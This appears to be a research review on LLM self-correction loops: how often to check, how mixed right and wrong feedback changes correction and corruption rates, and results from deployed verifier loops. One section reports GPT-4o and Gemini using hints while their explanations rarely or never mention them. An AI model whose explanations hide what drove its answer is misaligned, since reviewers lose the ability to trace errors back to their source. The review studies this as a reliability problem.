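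The experiment tested 13 interventions, including different prompts, mixed groups of models, changes to memory, and random disturbances every 30 rounds. None reliably restored the diversity of meaning. Additional training for diversity made separate conversations differ more, but only because each had degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the experiment could have missed modest effects. It is also weak evidence about accuracy, because the conversations had no right answer and none of the interventions checked what the models said. In a mathematics problem, convergence on the correct solution would be welcome.

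### Whether the effect of one check lasts

In *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, a post about his experiment, DeVilling writes that the effect of the check lasted for the rest of the sequence. His evidence is that the drafts with a check kept changing. But the drafts without a check also kept changing, by an average of 0.087 in rounds six and seven.

A model of repeated revision by Wu and colleagues explains why some change always remains. Suppose that drafts approach a stable text and that each round leaves a fraction ρ of the remaining distance, while random sampling adds at most σ. If the first draft is at distance d₀, the expected distance after *t* rounds is at most

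ρᵗd₀ + σ(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ)

In data on repeatedly revised abstracts, the estimated ρ is about 0.4. At that rate, 1 percent of the initial distance from the stable text remains after five rounds, and nearly all further change is random variation. The formula applies whether the stable text is right or wrong, so neither shrinking edits nor continued small ones show whether a check improved the answer.

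The convergence law predicts accuracy more directly. Suppose one check raises accuracy by 20 points and the model then revises alone with constant rates. Each round multiplies that advantage by α. If α is 0.8, about 4 points remain after seven rounds. If the model has stopped changing its answers, α is close to 1 and nearly all of the advantage remains. The stagnation that DeVilling describes could therefore protect a correction, since a model that only rephrases its answer will not make it wrong again.

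Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that when Llama 3 8B repeatedly corrected itself, its final accuracy did not depend on its starting accuracy. Even if a check had corrected every answer, the benefit would presumably not have lasted unless the system had also stopped the model from revising.

A correction may last longer if it stays in the model's context. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted a passage of text along the way. He grouped the texts by similarity and counted the loops that the insertion moved out of their original group and that were still outside it at the end. With a 400-token insertion (about 300 words), these made up about 36 percent of loops that kept only the latest 12,000 characters and about half of loops that kept the full history. With 1,500 tokens, the share of full-history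 loops rose to between 75 and 80 percent.

Fewer loops stayed in the particular group that the insertion had led them to. About 16 percent of loops with limited memory did, compared with 51 percent of those with the full history and a 1,500-token insertion. Even without an insertion, two runs from the same prompt ended in different groups about 35 percent of the time, so comparing only endpoints would exaggerate the insertion's effect.

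Kaplanski also tested loops in which each output replaced everything before it. When the inserted passage became the next text in the loop, nearly every loop changed groups, because the earlier text was gone. When the model saw the passage for one step but wrote the next text itself, only 12 to 32 percent of loops changed groups. In The Mirror Loop, each round similarly began with the previous draft, so the result of the check could last only if the model wrote it into the new draft.

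These experiments tracked the content of the texts, not their correctness, and the inserted passages were not corrections. A false statement that stays in the context could have an equally lasting effect.

Wu and colleagues tested whether an intervention's effect lasts in a different kind of system, an agent learning to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. After 50,000 steps of training, the agent never succeeded. They then trained it on examples from an expert and returned it to its original training for another 100,000 steps. With 20,000 examples, its success rate was 70.0 percent immediately afterwards and 65.8 percent at the end. With 10,000, it was 16.0 percent and then 21.2 percent. With 1,000 examples or none, it remained at zero. A single large enough intervention therefore had a lasting effect, but it changed the agent's parameters, which feedback in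 a prompt does not do.

The closest comparison between single and repeated interventions comes from Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. They ran a 12-turn conversation with each of nine fictional users under each of three policies, 27 in total. One policy intervened periodically to ground the conversation, another gave the model a safety-oriented role once, and the third did not intervene. Two GPT models rated how strongly the assistant endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

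Periodic grounding lowered the average rating by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. Its average was only 0.03 points lower than the one-time role's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.20 lower to 0.18 higher. This is weak evidence that repetition is unnecessary, because the two interventions differed in content as well as timing. If the role description stayed in the context, the model could also see it in every turn. A model can also endorse fewer unsupported beliefs without answering more questions correctly.

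### How far apart to space checks

Frequent checks help when a system would otherwise build on its mistakes. Suppose a typist strikes letters at random, and an error-free checker makes the typist retype anything that contains a mistake. With a check after each letter, the typist needs an average of 26 attempts per letter. With a check after every third letter, the typist must retype the whole group if any letter is wrong, so each group takes an average of 26³, or 17,576, attempts. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to explain why the spacing of checks matters.

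Checking each step instead of groups of steps helps much less if most steps are right. A model that gets 95 percent of its steps right has to write an average of 3.2 steps to complete three correct ones if a sound checker tests each step, and 3.5 if it tests them in groups of three. For a model that gets half of its steps right, the averages are 6 and 24.

In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a generator model wrote several possible next steps for each partial solution to a mathematics problem. A verifier, a separate model that scores reasoning, selected the best ones. The generator then extended these until the next check, *g* steps later. The verifier scores every step when *g* = 1 and only complete solutions when *g* is at its largest.

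If the system checks every *g* steps, keeps *w* partial solutions, and writes *m* alternative steps for each at every check, then for each step of progress the generator writes w(m + g − 1)/g steps and the verifier scores wm/g candidates. With four alternatives, checking every third step instead of every step reduces the writing from 4w to 2w steps and the scoring from 4w to about 1.3w candidates. Checking less often therefore also means fewer alternatives overall, and most of the computation saved comes from writing less. The system can use the saved computation to keep more partial solutions.

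Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the strongest generator, did best with a check every three steps when given a medium or large compute budget. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, checking every three steps reached about 88 percent accuracy with a quarter of the compute that checking every step needed to reach 87.5 percent. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, paired with a larger verifier, did best with a check every two steps and did worse with one every four. Llama 3.2 3B, which has no special training in mathematics, did best with a check at every step. With very small compute budgets, frequent checks were generally safer.

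The effect of difficulty is less clear. On the hardest MATH problems, the system often needed a check every step or two to stay close to its best accuracy, especially with a small budget. But on AIME problems, which are harder still, all three pairs of models tended to do better with less frequent checks. Chen and colleagues suggest that a broader search may work better on AIME, or that the verifier may judge individual AIME steps less reliably. If the second explanation is right, frequent checks help on hard problems only when the verifier can judge the steps reliably.

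These results may not carry over to loops that revise, because the verifier only selects candidates and the generator never fixes them. If the verifier wrongly rejects a good partial solution, another good one may survive, whereas a revision loop with a single answer has no other candidate to use.

In robotics, the spacing of checks also determines how long a mistake can continue. *Agentic Robot* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used one model to divide a task into smaller goals, another to control a simulated robot arm, and a third to judge from recent camera images whether the arm had achieved the current goal and, if not, whether it was stuck. If it was stuck, the system lifted the gripper and tried again. Checking every 20 frames, or two seconds, instead of every 10 lowered accuracy by 1.2 percent and the computing load by 48 percent. If a mistake begins at a random moment, the next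 check comes an average of one second later at the wider spacing and half a second later at the narrower one. The extra computing might be worthwhile for a task in which letting a mistake continue for another half second could cause serious damage.

Some systems check text as the model writes it. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a checker running on an ordinary processor looked for errors and triggered corrections while the model was answering. Compared with no checking, accuracy rose from 62.4 to 68.0 percent for Qwen3 30B, from 45.2 to 48.2 percent for Gemma 4 12B, and from 23.4 to 24.8 percent for Qwen3 4B. Answers became only 6 to 7 percent longer. *Once-More*, which also steers a model while it writes, reports better results than other self-correction methods, but those methods differ from it in much more than timing. Neither paper included a group that received a single check,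 so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from checking continuously.

### Wasted checks and harmful checks

An extra check is wasteful if it doesn't change the answers, and harmful if it makes the model lose more right answers than it gains. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, more than half of the verifier's scores changed by less than 1 percent of the scale over two steps. Many of the checks therefore added little information, but they didn't make the solutions worse. They could still lower accuracy under a fixed compute budget, because compute used for scoring was not available for new candidates. With more compute, the same checks would be wasteful but wouldn't lower accuracy.

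More compute does not remove the harm that a lenient checker causes in a revision loop. The lenient checker that Jin and colleagues tested on medical images lowered accuracy over five rounds, while MirageCheck, which ran just as often, led to higher final accuracy on all five datasets. Check quality can also change from round to round, as the falling specificity in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* suggests.

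Counting the answers that each round corrects and spoils shows whether the round is wasteful or harmful. By that measure, the fourth round of the CRITIC experiment still helped, but a full pass of checking and revision gained only half a point.

### The best moment for code, mathematics and ideas

In a loop, answers tend to be right at different points for different kinds of task. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tested four models over 12 turns on 50 coding problems, 50 difficult mathematics problems and 50 requests for scientific ideas. Some prompts were vague, such as "Improve it", while others asked for a particular quality, such as faster code or a more detailed solution. None told the model whether its answer was right. After the first turn, the model saw only its latest output and the new instruction, not the original problem.

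The code was usually best in the first turn. With a prompt that asked for speed, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 90 percent of problems in the first turn, but the strong models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. The missing problem statement probably contributed, because a model that can't see the requirements may remove something the tests depend on. In such a loop, a check is most useful right after the first draft, so that the system can keep code that already works. If the only check came in the fourth turn, most of the programs would already be broken.

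In mathematics, right answers came later. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, averaged over all prompts, rose from 6.9 percent in the first turn to 40.5 percent in the twelfth. Final accuracy was about 82 percent with a prompt to elaborate on each step, 34 percent with "Improve it", and at most 22 percent with a prompt for an alternative method. For a small model on problems this difficult, 82 percent is surprisingly high. A Gemini model graded the answers against the reference solutions, and longer explanations may have influenced it, so the result needs independent grading.

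The best time to check ideas depended on the quality the user wanted. Requests for novelty produced more original ideas in the early turns, but the ideas became less feasible over time, so a reviewer who wanted originality would do well to check early. With requests for practicality, Claude's ideas earned nearly perfect ratings for clarity and feasibility by the eighth turn, so a reviewer who wanted a workable plan could wait.

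Llama produced the right answer to 46 of the 50 mathematics problems at least once by the twelfth turn, but its average accuracy in that turn was 40.5 percent. The 46 probably include successes from all the prompts, so a single run would have found fewer. A sound checker that tested every turn and saved the first right answer would have kept all of these answers. A check only at the end would have missed any that the model had since replaced.

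## Experiments that mix correct and incorrect inputs

Researchers have tested at least four kinds of mixed input:

- a single message that is partly right, such as an accurate report with one wrong date;
- a series of messages, some right and some wrong;
- a set of candidate answers, of which only some are right;
- a true statement that does not apply to the question, such as last year's price when the question is about this year's.

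Most of the experiments measure one answer or one revision, so they can show how a mixture changes the correction and corruption rates in a single round, but not how accuracy changes over many rounds.

### Solutions from a weaker and a stronger model

In Reitich's arithmetic experiments, one model received a series of worked solutions of mixed quality from another. The counts below come from one batch of 500 problems. In one version, Llama 3.2 received solutions from Mistral, and in the other the two models swapped roles.

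| | Llama 3.2 with Mistral's solutions | Mistral with Llama 3.2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 | 263 of 327 |
| Right answers spoiled | 114 of 419 | 10 of 173 |
| Accuracy with the solutions | 67.4% | 85.2% |

In the first version, Llama changed 114 right answers to wrong ones. Even if it had corrected all 81 of its wrong answers, it would have ended with 33 fewer right answers than it started with.

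Mistral's final accuracy is close to Llama's accuracy alone, so Mistral could have done nearly as well by copying Llama. Llama was more selective, since copying Mistral would have lowered its accuracy to about 35 percent. If Mistral's worked solutions were right on the same problems that it solved alone, Llama received wrong solutions to at least 246 problems it had answered correctly, and it kept more than half of those correct answers.

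Reitich also tested whether another model's material makes a model more likely to break its own working code. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 Python tasks, and 357 of the programs passed their tests. It then revised each of these 357 under two conditions, once with only the task and the program, and once with a helper artifact from Mistral added. Revision broke 28 programs without the artifact and 100 with it. Seventeen broke under both conditions, 83 only with the artifact, and 11 only without it.

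The experiment left out the 603 programs that failed at first, so it can't show whether the artifacts would have helped overall. To offset the 72 extra breakages, the artifacts would have had to help Llama repair 72 more of the failing programs, or about 12 percent of them. The comparison also pools good and bad artifacts, so it can't show whether wrong code caused the extra breakages or whether any alternative would have led Llama to change a working program.

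### Right and wrong candidates in a different order

In another experiment, Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose among four candidate answers from Llama 3.2 for each of 200 GSM8K problems, first in their original order and then in a shuffled order. Llama's first candidate counted as the initial answer.

The reported rates imply that the initial answer was right on 148 problems. In the original order, Qwen corrected 13 wrong answers and spoiled two right ones, for an accuracy of 79.5 percent. In the shuffled order, it corrected 18 and spoiled 12, for 77.0 percent. Chance could easily explain this difference of five problems, but Qwen's choices changed a great deal. It picked the initial answer 79 percent of the time when that answer came first, and 28 percent of the time after shuffling. In the shuffled order, it still picked whichever candidate came first in 67.5 percent of cases. Its preference for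 the first position had therefore helped protect the initial answer in the original order.

This protection helped when no other candidate improved on the initial answer and hurt when one did. On the 28 problems where the initial answer was wrong and another candidate was right, shuffling raised the number of right choices from 13 to 18. On the 81 problems where the candidates differed but none improved on the initial answer, shuffling lowered the number from 58 to 48. All four candidates agreed on the remaining 91 problems, so the order made no difference.

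### True statements about the wrong year, place or person

In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of misleading statements, true ones that do not apply to the question and false ones that do. If a question asked for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, for example, the true statement might give the correct wage for 2016, and the false one might give that wage as the wage for 2015. Both support the same wrong option, so the comparison holds the question and the wrong answer constant.

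Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered 959 multiple-choice questions that included the option "Insufficient information". The table shows how often, averaged over the six models, a model chose the wrong option that a misleading statement supported, counting only questions it had answered correctly without any added statement.

| Statements in the prompt | True but inapplicable | False but applicable |
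|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct statement, then misleading one | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading statement, then correct one | 1.4% | 38.1% |

All six models chose the wrong option more often after the false statement than after the half-right one, although for OLMo 2 13B the difference was only 3.9 percentage points. This is probably because the mistake in the half-right statement is easier to notice. A model can spot the wrong year by comparing the statement with the question, but to spot a wrong wage it has to rely on its own memory over the text.

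The comparison is an imperfect test of the general claim because neither statement is half right in the ordinary sense. The inapplicable statement is entirely true, and the false one gives the right place and date but the wrong value. The statements differ in both truth and relevance, so the experiment can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

Results also varied widely around the averages. Inapplicable statements misled the models 7.6 percent of the time in one group of questions about places, but 73.6 percent of the time when the statements concerned a different person or thing with the same name. The groups came from different sources, so differences in wording may explain part of this gap.

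Some of the initially right answers were probably lucky guesses. From a subset of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues kept only those a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders. The inapplicable statements then misled the models 18.4 percent of the time, down from 27.7 percent, and the false statements misled them 55.3 percent of the time, down from 71.1 percent.

Recognizing that a statement doesn't apply reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. When asked in a separate request, the models correctly judged 62.4 percent of the inapplicable statements to be irrelevant. They chose the wrong option for 20.3 percent of the questions where they had made this judgment, compared with 66.1 percent where they had judged the statement relevant.

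Telling the models to use only applicable statements, and to abstain if there were none, reduced wrong choices from 29.3 to 15.1 percent. It also reduced right answers from 56.8 to 7.0 percent, because the models followed the instruction and abstained. In a loop, this would replace most of the right answers with no answer. Even when the only statement was the correct one, the instruction lowered accuracy from 98.7 to 91.3 percent.

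Irrelevant feedback can do much less harm to answers that are already wrong than to correct ones, as Wu and colleagues showed with mismatched feedback in a code-repair experiment.

The results for false statements also give a rough idea of how harm changes as the share of wrong input grows. If harm were proportional to that share, pairing a false statement with a correct one would mislead the models about 38 percent of the time, half the rate for a false statement alone. The models were misled at almost exactly that rate when the false statement came first, but only a tenth as often when the correct statement came first.

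### The position of a wrong claim

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) moved a wrong claim to different places in a prompt without changing its text. The experiment tested one model, Qwen3.5 27B, on four-option multiple-choice questions. The claim was a short note that named a wrong option, sometimes followed by a persuasive but false argument.

On 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts, its error rate without a note was about 1 percent. A bare note raised the error rate to 10.9 percent when placed at the end of the system message (the developer's instructions that come before the user's message) and to 21.7 percent when placed just after the answer options. Adding the false argument reversed this pattern, with an error rate of 67.2 percent when the note and argument came just before the question and 40.4 percent when they came after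 the options.

Moving the text from the end of the system message to the start of the user's message kept it before the question and changed the error rate by only 3 to 6 points. The error rate depended mainly on whether the model read the claim before or after the question. Ni's experiment does not explain why a bare note and an argument had opposite patterns.

Attributing the note to a professor or the session organizer instead of another participant also raised the error rate, by about 10 points for a bare note and 25 for a note with an argument. Confident wording raised it by 16 and 27 points, respectively, compared with hedged wording. Adding unrelated everyday sentences to the bare note, instead of an argument, lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points, so length alone does not explain the harm from false arguments.

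In *MISLEADQA*, short false statements did more harm when they came before a correct statement than when they came after it. Both statements followed the question, so this need not contradict the result for bare notes. A model that reads the false statement first may settle on it before reaching the correct one, or the false statement may do more harm because it is closer to the question. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

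### Earlier answers that stay in view

In a revision loop, a model usually sees its own earlier answer along with the feedback. Ni tested this kind of exchange on 100 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The model first answered each question, then received a note supporting either a wrong option or the right one. In some conditions, the prompt also contained the model's first answer and reasoning.

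| Message | First solution in view | Right answers abandoned after a wrong message | Wrong answers corrected after a right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare note | No | 27.6% | 80.2% |
| Bare note | Yes | 1.9% | 23.3% |
| Note with argument | No | 40.2% | 95.0% |
| Note with argument | Yes | 20.5% | 71.4% |

The model was more likely to keep its first answer, right or wrong, when the prompt included its first solution. It kept right answers about as often when the prompt attributed that solution to another participant, so the effect on right answers came mostly from the solution's content and not from the model recognizing its own work.

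In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a wrong earlier solution can lower a model's accuracy. Qwen3 8B solved 90.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems when it received each problem in a single prompt. Accuracy fell to 33.0 percent when the researchers inserted a wrong answer as the model's own earlier solution, and to 63.1 percent when the same answer was presented as a hint from the user. Lin and colleagues caution that the two formats differ in more than the stated source of the answer, so the gap does not show that the model trusted itself more than the user.

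Another experiment used conversations in which the errors arose naturally. The user revealed each problem in pieces, and the model replied after every piece, sometimes with a premature guess. By the end, the model had all the information it needed, but its accuracy was only 65.9 percent. When the same pieces arrived in one message, without the replies in between, accuracy was 87.4 percent. Most of the loss therefore came from the earlier replies, and little from splitting up the problem.

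A prompt to reset before answering raised accuracy in these conversations to 72.8 percent. Lin and colleagues raised it further, to 82.5 percent, by training the model to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have answered the complete problem. The trained model also scored 89.3 and 88.3 percent on the problems with planted wrong answers. In a narrow test, it could still use correct information from its earlier replies, which suggests that it had not simply learned to ignore them.

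### How many wrong messages a round can tolerate

Ni's figures make it possible to estimate how often feedback can be wrong before a round lowers accuracy. Let *w* be the share of messages that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong answers that a right message corrects, and *s* the share of right answers that a wrong message spoils. Suppose also that right messages never spoil right answers, that wrong messages never correct wrong ones, and that a message is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the answer is right. The correction rate is then (1 − w)r and the corruption rate is ws. With an initial accuracy of p₀, the round helps if

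w < (1 − p₀)r / [(1 − p₀)r + p₀s]

The table applies this formula to the four conditions.

| Message | First solution in view | Tolerable share of wrong messages at 80% accuracy | At 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare note | No | 42% | 13% |
| Bare note | Yes | 75% | 39% |
| Note with argument | No | 37% | 11% |
| Note with argument | Yes | 47% | 15% |

Arguments correct more errors than bare notes, but they also make wrong feedback more harmful. Arguments are the better choice if nearly all the messages are right. As the share of wrong messages grows, a bare note to a model that can see its own work becomes safer.

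These numbers are illustrations, not safe limits for a working system. They come from one model and from questions chosen because its answers to them were inconsistent. The 75 and 39 percent figures also depend on the 1.9 percent rate for abandoned answers, which is based on only a handful of cases. Real checkers may make more of their mistakes on problems that the model gets wrong. The loop could then tolerate more wrong messages, because fewer of them would reach right answers.

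### Hints that leave no trace in the explanation

In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hints that were all correct in some conditions and all incorrect in others. They did not test a mix of the two within a condition, but they measured how often the models' explanations acknowledged the hints.

GPT-4o solved 17.5 percent of a sample of AIME problems without a hint and 70.8 percent when the prompt contained the right answer, labeled as restricted data. Only 3.1 percent of its explanations mentioned that hint. When the prompt attributed the right answer to a professor, Gemini's accuracy rose from 68.5 to 94.4 percent, but its explanations never mentioned the hint. When the professor's hint was an expression to calculate instead of the answer, 78 percent of Gemini's explanations mentioned it.

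Wrong hints lowered average accuracy on GSM-Hard, a more difficult version of GSM8K, from 67.7 to 58.2 percent for GPT-4o and from 68.0 to 45.0 percent for Gemini. The effect on Gemini's AIME accuracy is harder to judge, because Marioriyad and colleagues scored only answers in the required format. Without hints, 73 percent of Gemini's answers were in that format, but only about 35 percent were when the hint stated a wrong answer outright. The problems still scored may have been easier or harder than average.

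Both models are now old, and another model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether the explanations acknowledged the hints. The results are still a reason to be cautious about using explanations as evidence. If an explanation doesn't mention a hint, a reviewer may not see that a wrong answer came from the feedback, although the omission doesn't make the answer wrong.

### Confidence after misleading context

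If wrong information made a model less confident, a system could use the drop in confidence as a warning. To test whether it does, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, used GPT-4.1 mini to insert plausible errors into correct passages that accompanied 3,000 factual questions. Three models then answered each question 15 times without a passage, with the correct passage, and with the altered one.

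When given the altered passages, the models usually answered incorrectly many questions that they had usually answered correctly before. Their measured uncertainty on these questions stayed low. The study did not record what share of each passage was false, so it can't show whether a passage with one error misleads models more or less than one with several.

The evidence that confidence rises is weaker because it comes from a single example. Qwen2.5 7B was given the false claim that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 presidential election in the United States. When asked who the president was, the model answered with this invented name and assigned higher scores to its chosen words than when it had answered "Joe Biden" without the claim.

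The measure of uncertainty also has limitations. For each word, or part of a word, that a model writes, it computes a score for every possible choice. If a₁ to a_K are the K highest scores, Zhou and colleagues calculate uncertainty as

K / [(a₁ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1)]

Higher scores mean lower measured uncertainty, but adding the same amount to every score would also lower it without changing the probability of any word. When comparing misled answers, the researchers also averaged only the least uncertain parts of each answer. A low average shows that the model was confident about some of its words, but not necessarily about the one that made the answer wrong.

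### Corrections that are too strong

Even relevant information can push an answer too far. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model would output 6. A push of 4 is ideal. A push of 6 overshoots to 12, which is still closer than 6, but any push above 8 makes the error larger.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Gap Correction Helps*, apply this idea to the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent answers inside a model. (This is a different group from the one behind *MISLEADQA*.) Let e be the difference between the model's unaided answer and the right one, and g the change caused by the added information. The new error is e + g, and its squared length is

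‖e + g‖² = ‖e‖² + 2e·g + ‖g‖²

This is smaller than the original ‖e‖² if

‖g‖ / (2‖e‖) < ρ

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between g and the ideal direction, −e. If the direction is perfect, ρ is 1, and the information helps as long as the change is less than twice as long as the original error. If the direction is off by 60 degrees, ρ is 0.5, and the change must be shorter than the error itself. At 90 degrees or more, no change can help.

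The condition suggests one reason feedback can damage good answers. As the original error approaches zero, so does the largest change that can still help. However, a small movement in these vectors may not change the model's answer, so the formula does not predict how many right answers will become wrong.

The experiments used four models with about 8 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. The added information was worked examples, relevant knowledge, or records of earlier problems. Accuracy rose with the strength of the correction until about 0.8, then fell. The researchers rescaled their measure to combine results from different models and datasets, so 0.8 does not mean that the best correction removes 80 percent of an error.

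When information increased the error, it more often pushed the answer in the wrong direction than overshot the correct one. Successful corrections usually pushed it in the right direction, but too weakly to remove the whole error. Based on these findings, the researchers built a method that screens out information likely to push the wrong way, then selects the strongest of what remains. It reduced errors by an average of 5.9 percent relative to other selection methods.

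The study included only questions that the models had failed to answer without help, so it cannot show whether overshoot raises the corruption rate by breaking right answers. The fall in accuracy beyond the turning point means that stronger corrections fixed fewer wrong answers, which is evidence that overshoot can lower the correction rate.

### Errors that return as sources

When a model's output becomes a source for later outputs, an error can survive even if no one endorses it. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) studied this with articles that contained both true and false accounts. For example, an article might report two possible locations for an event without saying which is right, and the next writer could then repeat the false one.

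Four models each wrote articles about 12 factual claims over five rounds, with two writers per round. Every input included six copies of the false account and two of the correct one. From the third round, each writer in half of the runs also received the two articles from the previous round. Writers in the other runs instead received outside material, three-quarters of which contained the false account.

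In the final round, feeding generated articles back increased the share of new articles that contained the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points, but reduced the share that explicitly endorsed it by 8.33 points. With 96 final articles in each condition, these differences amount to seven and eight articles. They also varied between claims and models. The increase may have occurred because generated articles often included both the correct and the false account, while a quarter of the outside material contained only the correct one.

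Liu also removed only the specific false details from some of the returned articles. Across the 12 claims, later writers repeated the errors about as often as before. The error remained in the writers' input because the other sources still contained six copies of the false account. In a revision loop, correcting one message may similarly achieve little if other messages in the context repeat the mistake.

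## Evidence from working systems and human reviewers

Studies of working systems use realistic tasks, but a high pass rate doesn't show that the check helped. Suppose a company's agent checks every report before sending it, and 95 percent of the reports are right. Without the check, the figure might have been 80, 95 or 97 percent. To find out, someone has to run the same tasks without the check, or at least count how many outputs the check corrected and how many it spoiled.

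Of the studies below, only the ones on code review use records of ordinary work. The others test finished systems on stored tasks or run experiments with people.

### An agent that rereads its spreadsheets

Dastidar tested Leni, his company's agent for business analysis, on 400 spreadsheet tasks from a public benchmark. Leni ran in the configuration customers use, but this is a vendor's test of its own product, not a record of customers' work.

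In each task, Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook and saves it. The tool it uses to write formulas does not calculate them, so Claude can't see their results. The spreadsheet program LibreOffice then recalculates the workbook, and the system reads the values back. A small model that Leni trained for this purpose compares the values with the task. If it finds a discrepancy, Claude makes a correction and the small model checks again, for at most two rounds. Recalculating the same workbook always gives the same values, but the small model's comparison can be wrong.

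The loop ran on 397 of the tasks. The checker passed 357 correct workbooks and 32 wrong ones. It flagged eight, all of them wrong, and Claude repaired six. The catch rate was 20 percent (8 of 40), and the fix rate was 75 percent (6 of 8). The checker raised no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

The six repairs raised accuracy from 89.75 to 91.25 percent. Claude scored 80.25 percent on the public leaderboard with a minimal prompt, so most of the 11-point gain came from the prompts and software around the model. If the company had reported only the total, readers could have credited the loop with the whole gain.

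Dastidar estimates that a better checker could add up to 8 points. This assumes that Claude would repair all 32 missed errors. At the measured fix rate, it would repair 24, for a gain of 6 points.

The same test shows how a pass rate can mislead. Claude changed 26 workbooks in the first round and sent them into a second, and 22 of them ended up right. But the loop fixed only six workbooks, so at least 16 of the 22 must have been right without it. The paper does not explain why Claude changed 26 workbooks when the checker flagged only eight.

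Dastidar also had Claude check its own workbooks in place of the small model, and the number of rescues fell from six to two. After a similar swap on a benchmark of 100 questions with false premises, the share of questions that the system correctly rejected fell by 4 to 5 points. He concludes that the checker should be independent of the model that wrote the output. This fits the finding by Jin and colleagues that models accept their own errors more readily than those of others, but Dastidar's results are weak evidence by themselves. Each comes from a single run, and he advises treating differences of less than about 3 points as unresolved. The loss of four rescues is a difference of only 1 point. The small model also had special training in comparing values, which may explain the results instead of its independence. Testing a general model from another company as the checker would help separate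 the two explanations.

Dastidar acknowledges that the benefit of checking in long chains of steps remains untested. He had believed the benefit was larger on GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks require many steps with tools. The company had reported a GAIA score of 77.6 percent, but he then found that this figure mixed results from single attempts with the best of several attempts. The corrected score was 75.2 percent, and the loop contributed an estimated gain of about 1 point, no more than on spreadsheets.

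### Labels that swing back and forth

*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system that searches clinical notes for six warning signs of colorectal cancer and for a family history of the disease. The study compared the system's labels for 578 existing notes from a health system in Dallas with those of one clinician. The test was retrospective, so the labels did not affect anyone's care.

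Llama 3.1 8B decides whether each finding is present and quotes the note as evidence. The system then checks that the quotation appears in the note and prompts the model to judge whether the quotation supports the finding. In one case, Llama reported abdominal pain and quoted a passage about rectal bleeding. The quotation was genuine, so only the second check could catch the mistake. When Llama reports that a finding is absent, the system searches the note for evidence the model overlooked.

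Of 4,033 claims, 367 (9.1 percent) failed a check and entered refinement, which allowed up to five rounds.

| Outcome | Claims | Share of the 367 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled with a changed label | 80 | 21.8% |
| Settled with the label unchanged | 226 | 61.6% |
| Swung back and forth until the limit | 59 | 16.1% |
| Processing error | 2 | 0.5% |

The system marked the 59 unsettled claims and the two errors for human review, but the published scores are based on the labels at the end of the loop. A claim leaves the loop as soon as a round keeps its label, so the 59 must have changed label in all five rounds. Five changes would leave each claim with the opposite of its original label, whereas a limit of four rounds would have left it with the original. This probably explains why 133 final labels differed from the original ones when only 80 claims had settled on a new label.

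Hooman and colleagues scored the same labels before and after the loop, which gives a clear comparison that many studies of working systems lack. Precision, the share of reported findings that were present, rose from 76.4 to 84.9 percent, while the share of real findings that the system reported stayed at about 70 percent. The loop corrected 98 labels and spoiled 35. The published scores imply that about 360 labels were wrong at first, which gives a correction rate of about 27 percent and a corruption rate of about 1 percent. Overall accuracy rose from about 91.1 to 92.6 percent.

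Most of the benefit came from a few clinical findings. For rectal pain, where fewer than half of the initial positive labels were right, the loop corrected 43 labels and made 8 correct ones wrong. For diarrhea, constipation and weight loss combined, it corrected 7 and made 15 wrong. About nine in ten of the initial positive labels for those three symptoms were right, so the loop had little to fix.

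An additional check made the results worse. Hooman and colleagues selected 571 negative labels that the model had been relatively uncertain about, 53 of which were wrong. A further review of these labels recovered five missed findings but introduced 35 false ones.

### Removing one of three verifiers

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a system called FORGE in a case study of software for three robots. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a control program in Java, and FORGE translates it into mathematical models for three verification tools. Dafny checks whether each action meets its specification. FDR4 looks for sequences of events after which the program gets stuck or runs forever without responding. Isabelle proves properties that must hold in every state. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for the next round.

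None of 30 single attempts passed all three tools, but all 15 runs with feedback did so within two or three rounds. Wei and colleagues then ran the loop 15 more times, showing Claude only the errors from compiling and translating the program, not the verifiers' results. These loops stopped once those errors were gone, but every program still failed at least one verifier.

The loops with hidden results ran for fewer rounds on average, which could account for some of the difference. However, all ten that had a second round still failed, while 12 of the 15 runs with full feedback had passed by the second round. The verifiers' feedback therefore seems to have helped, at least for these three programs.

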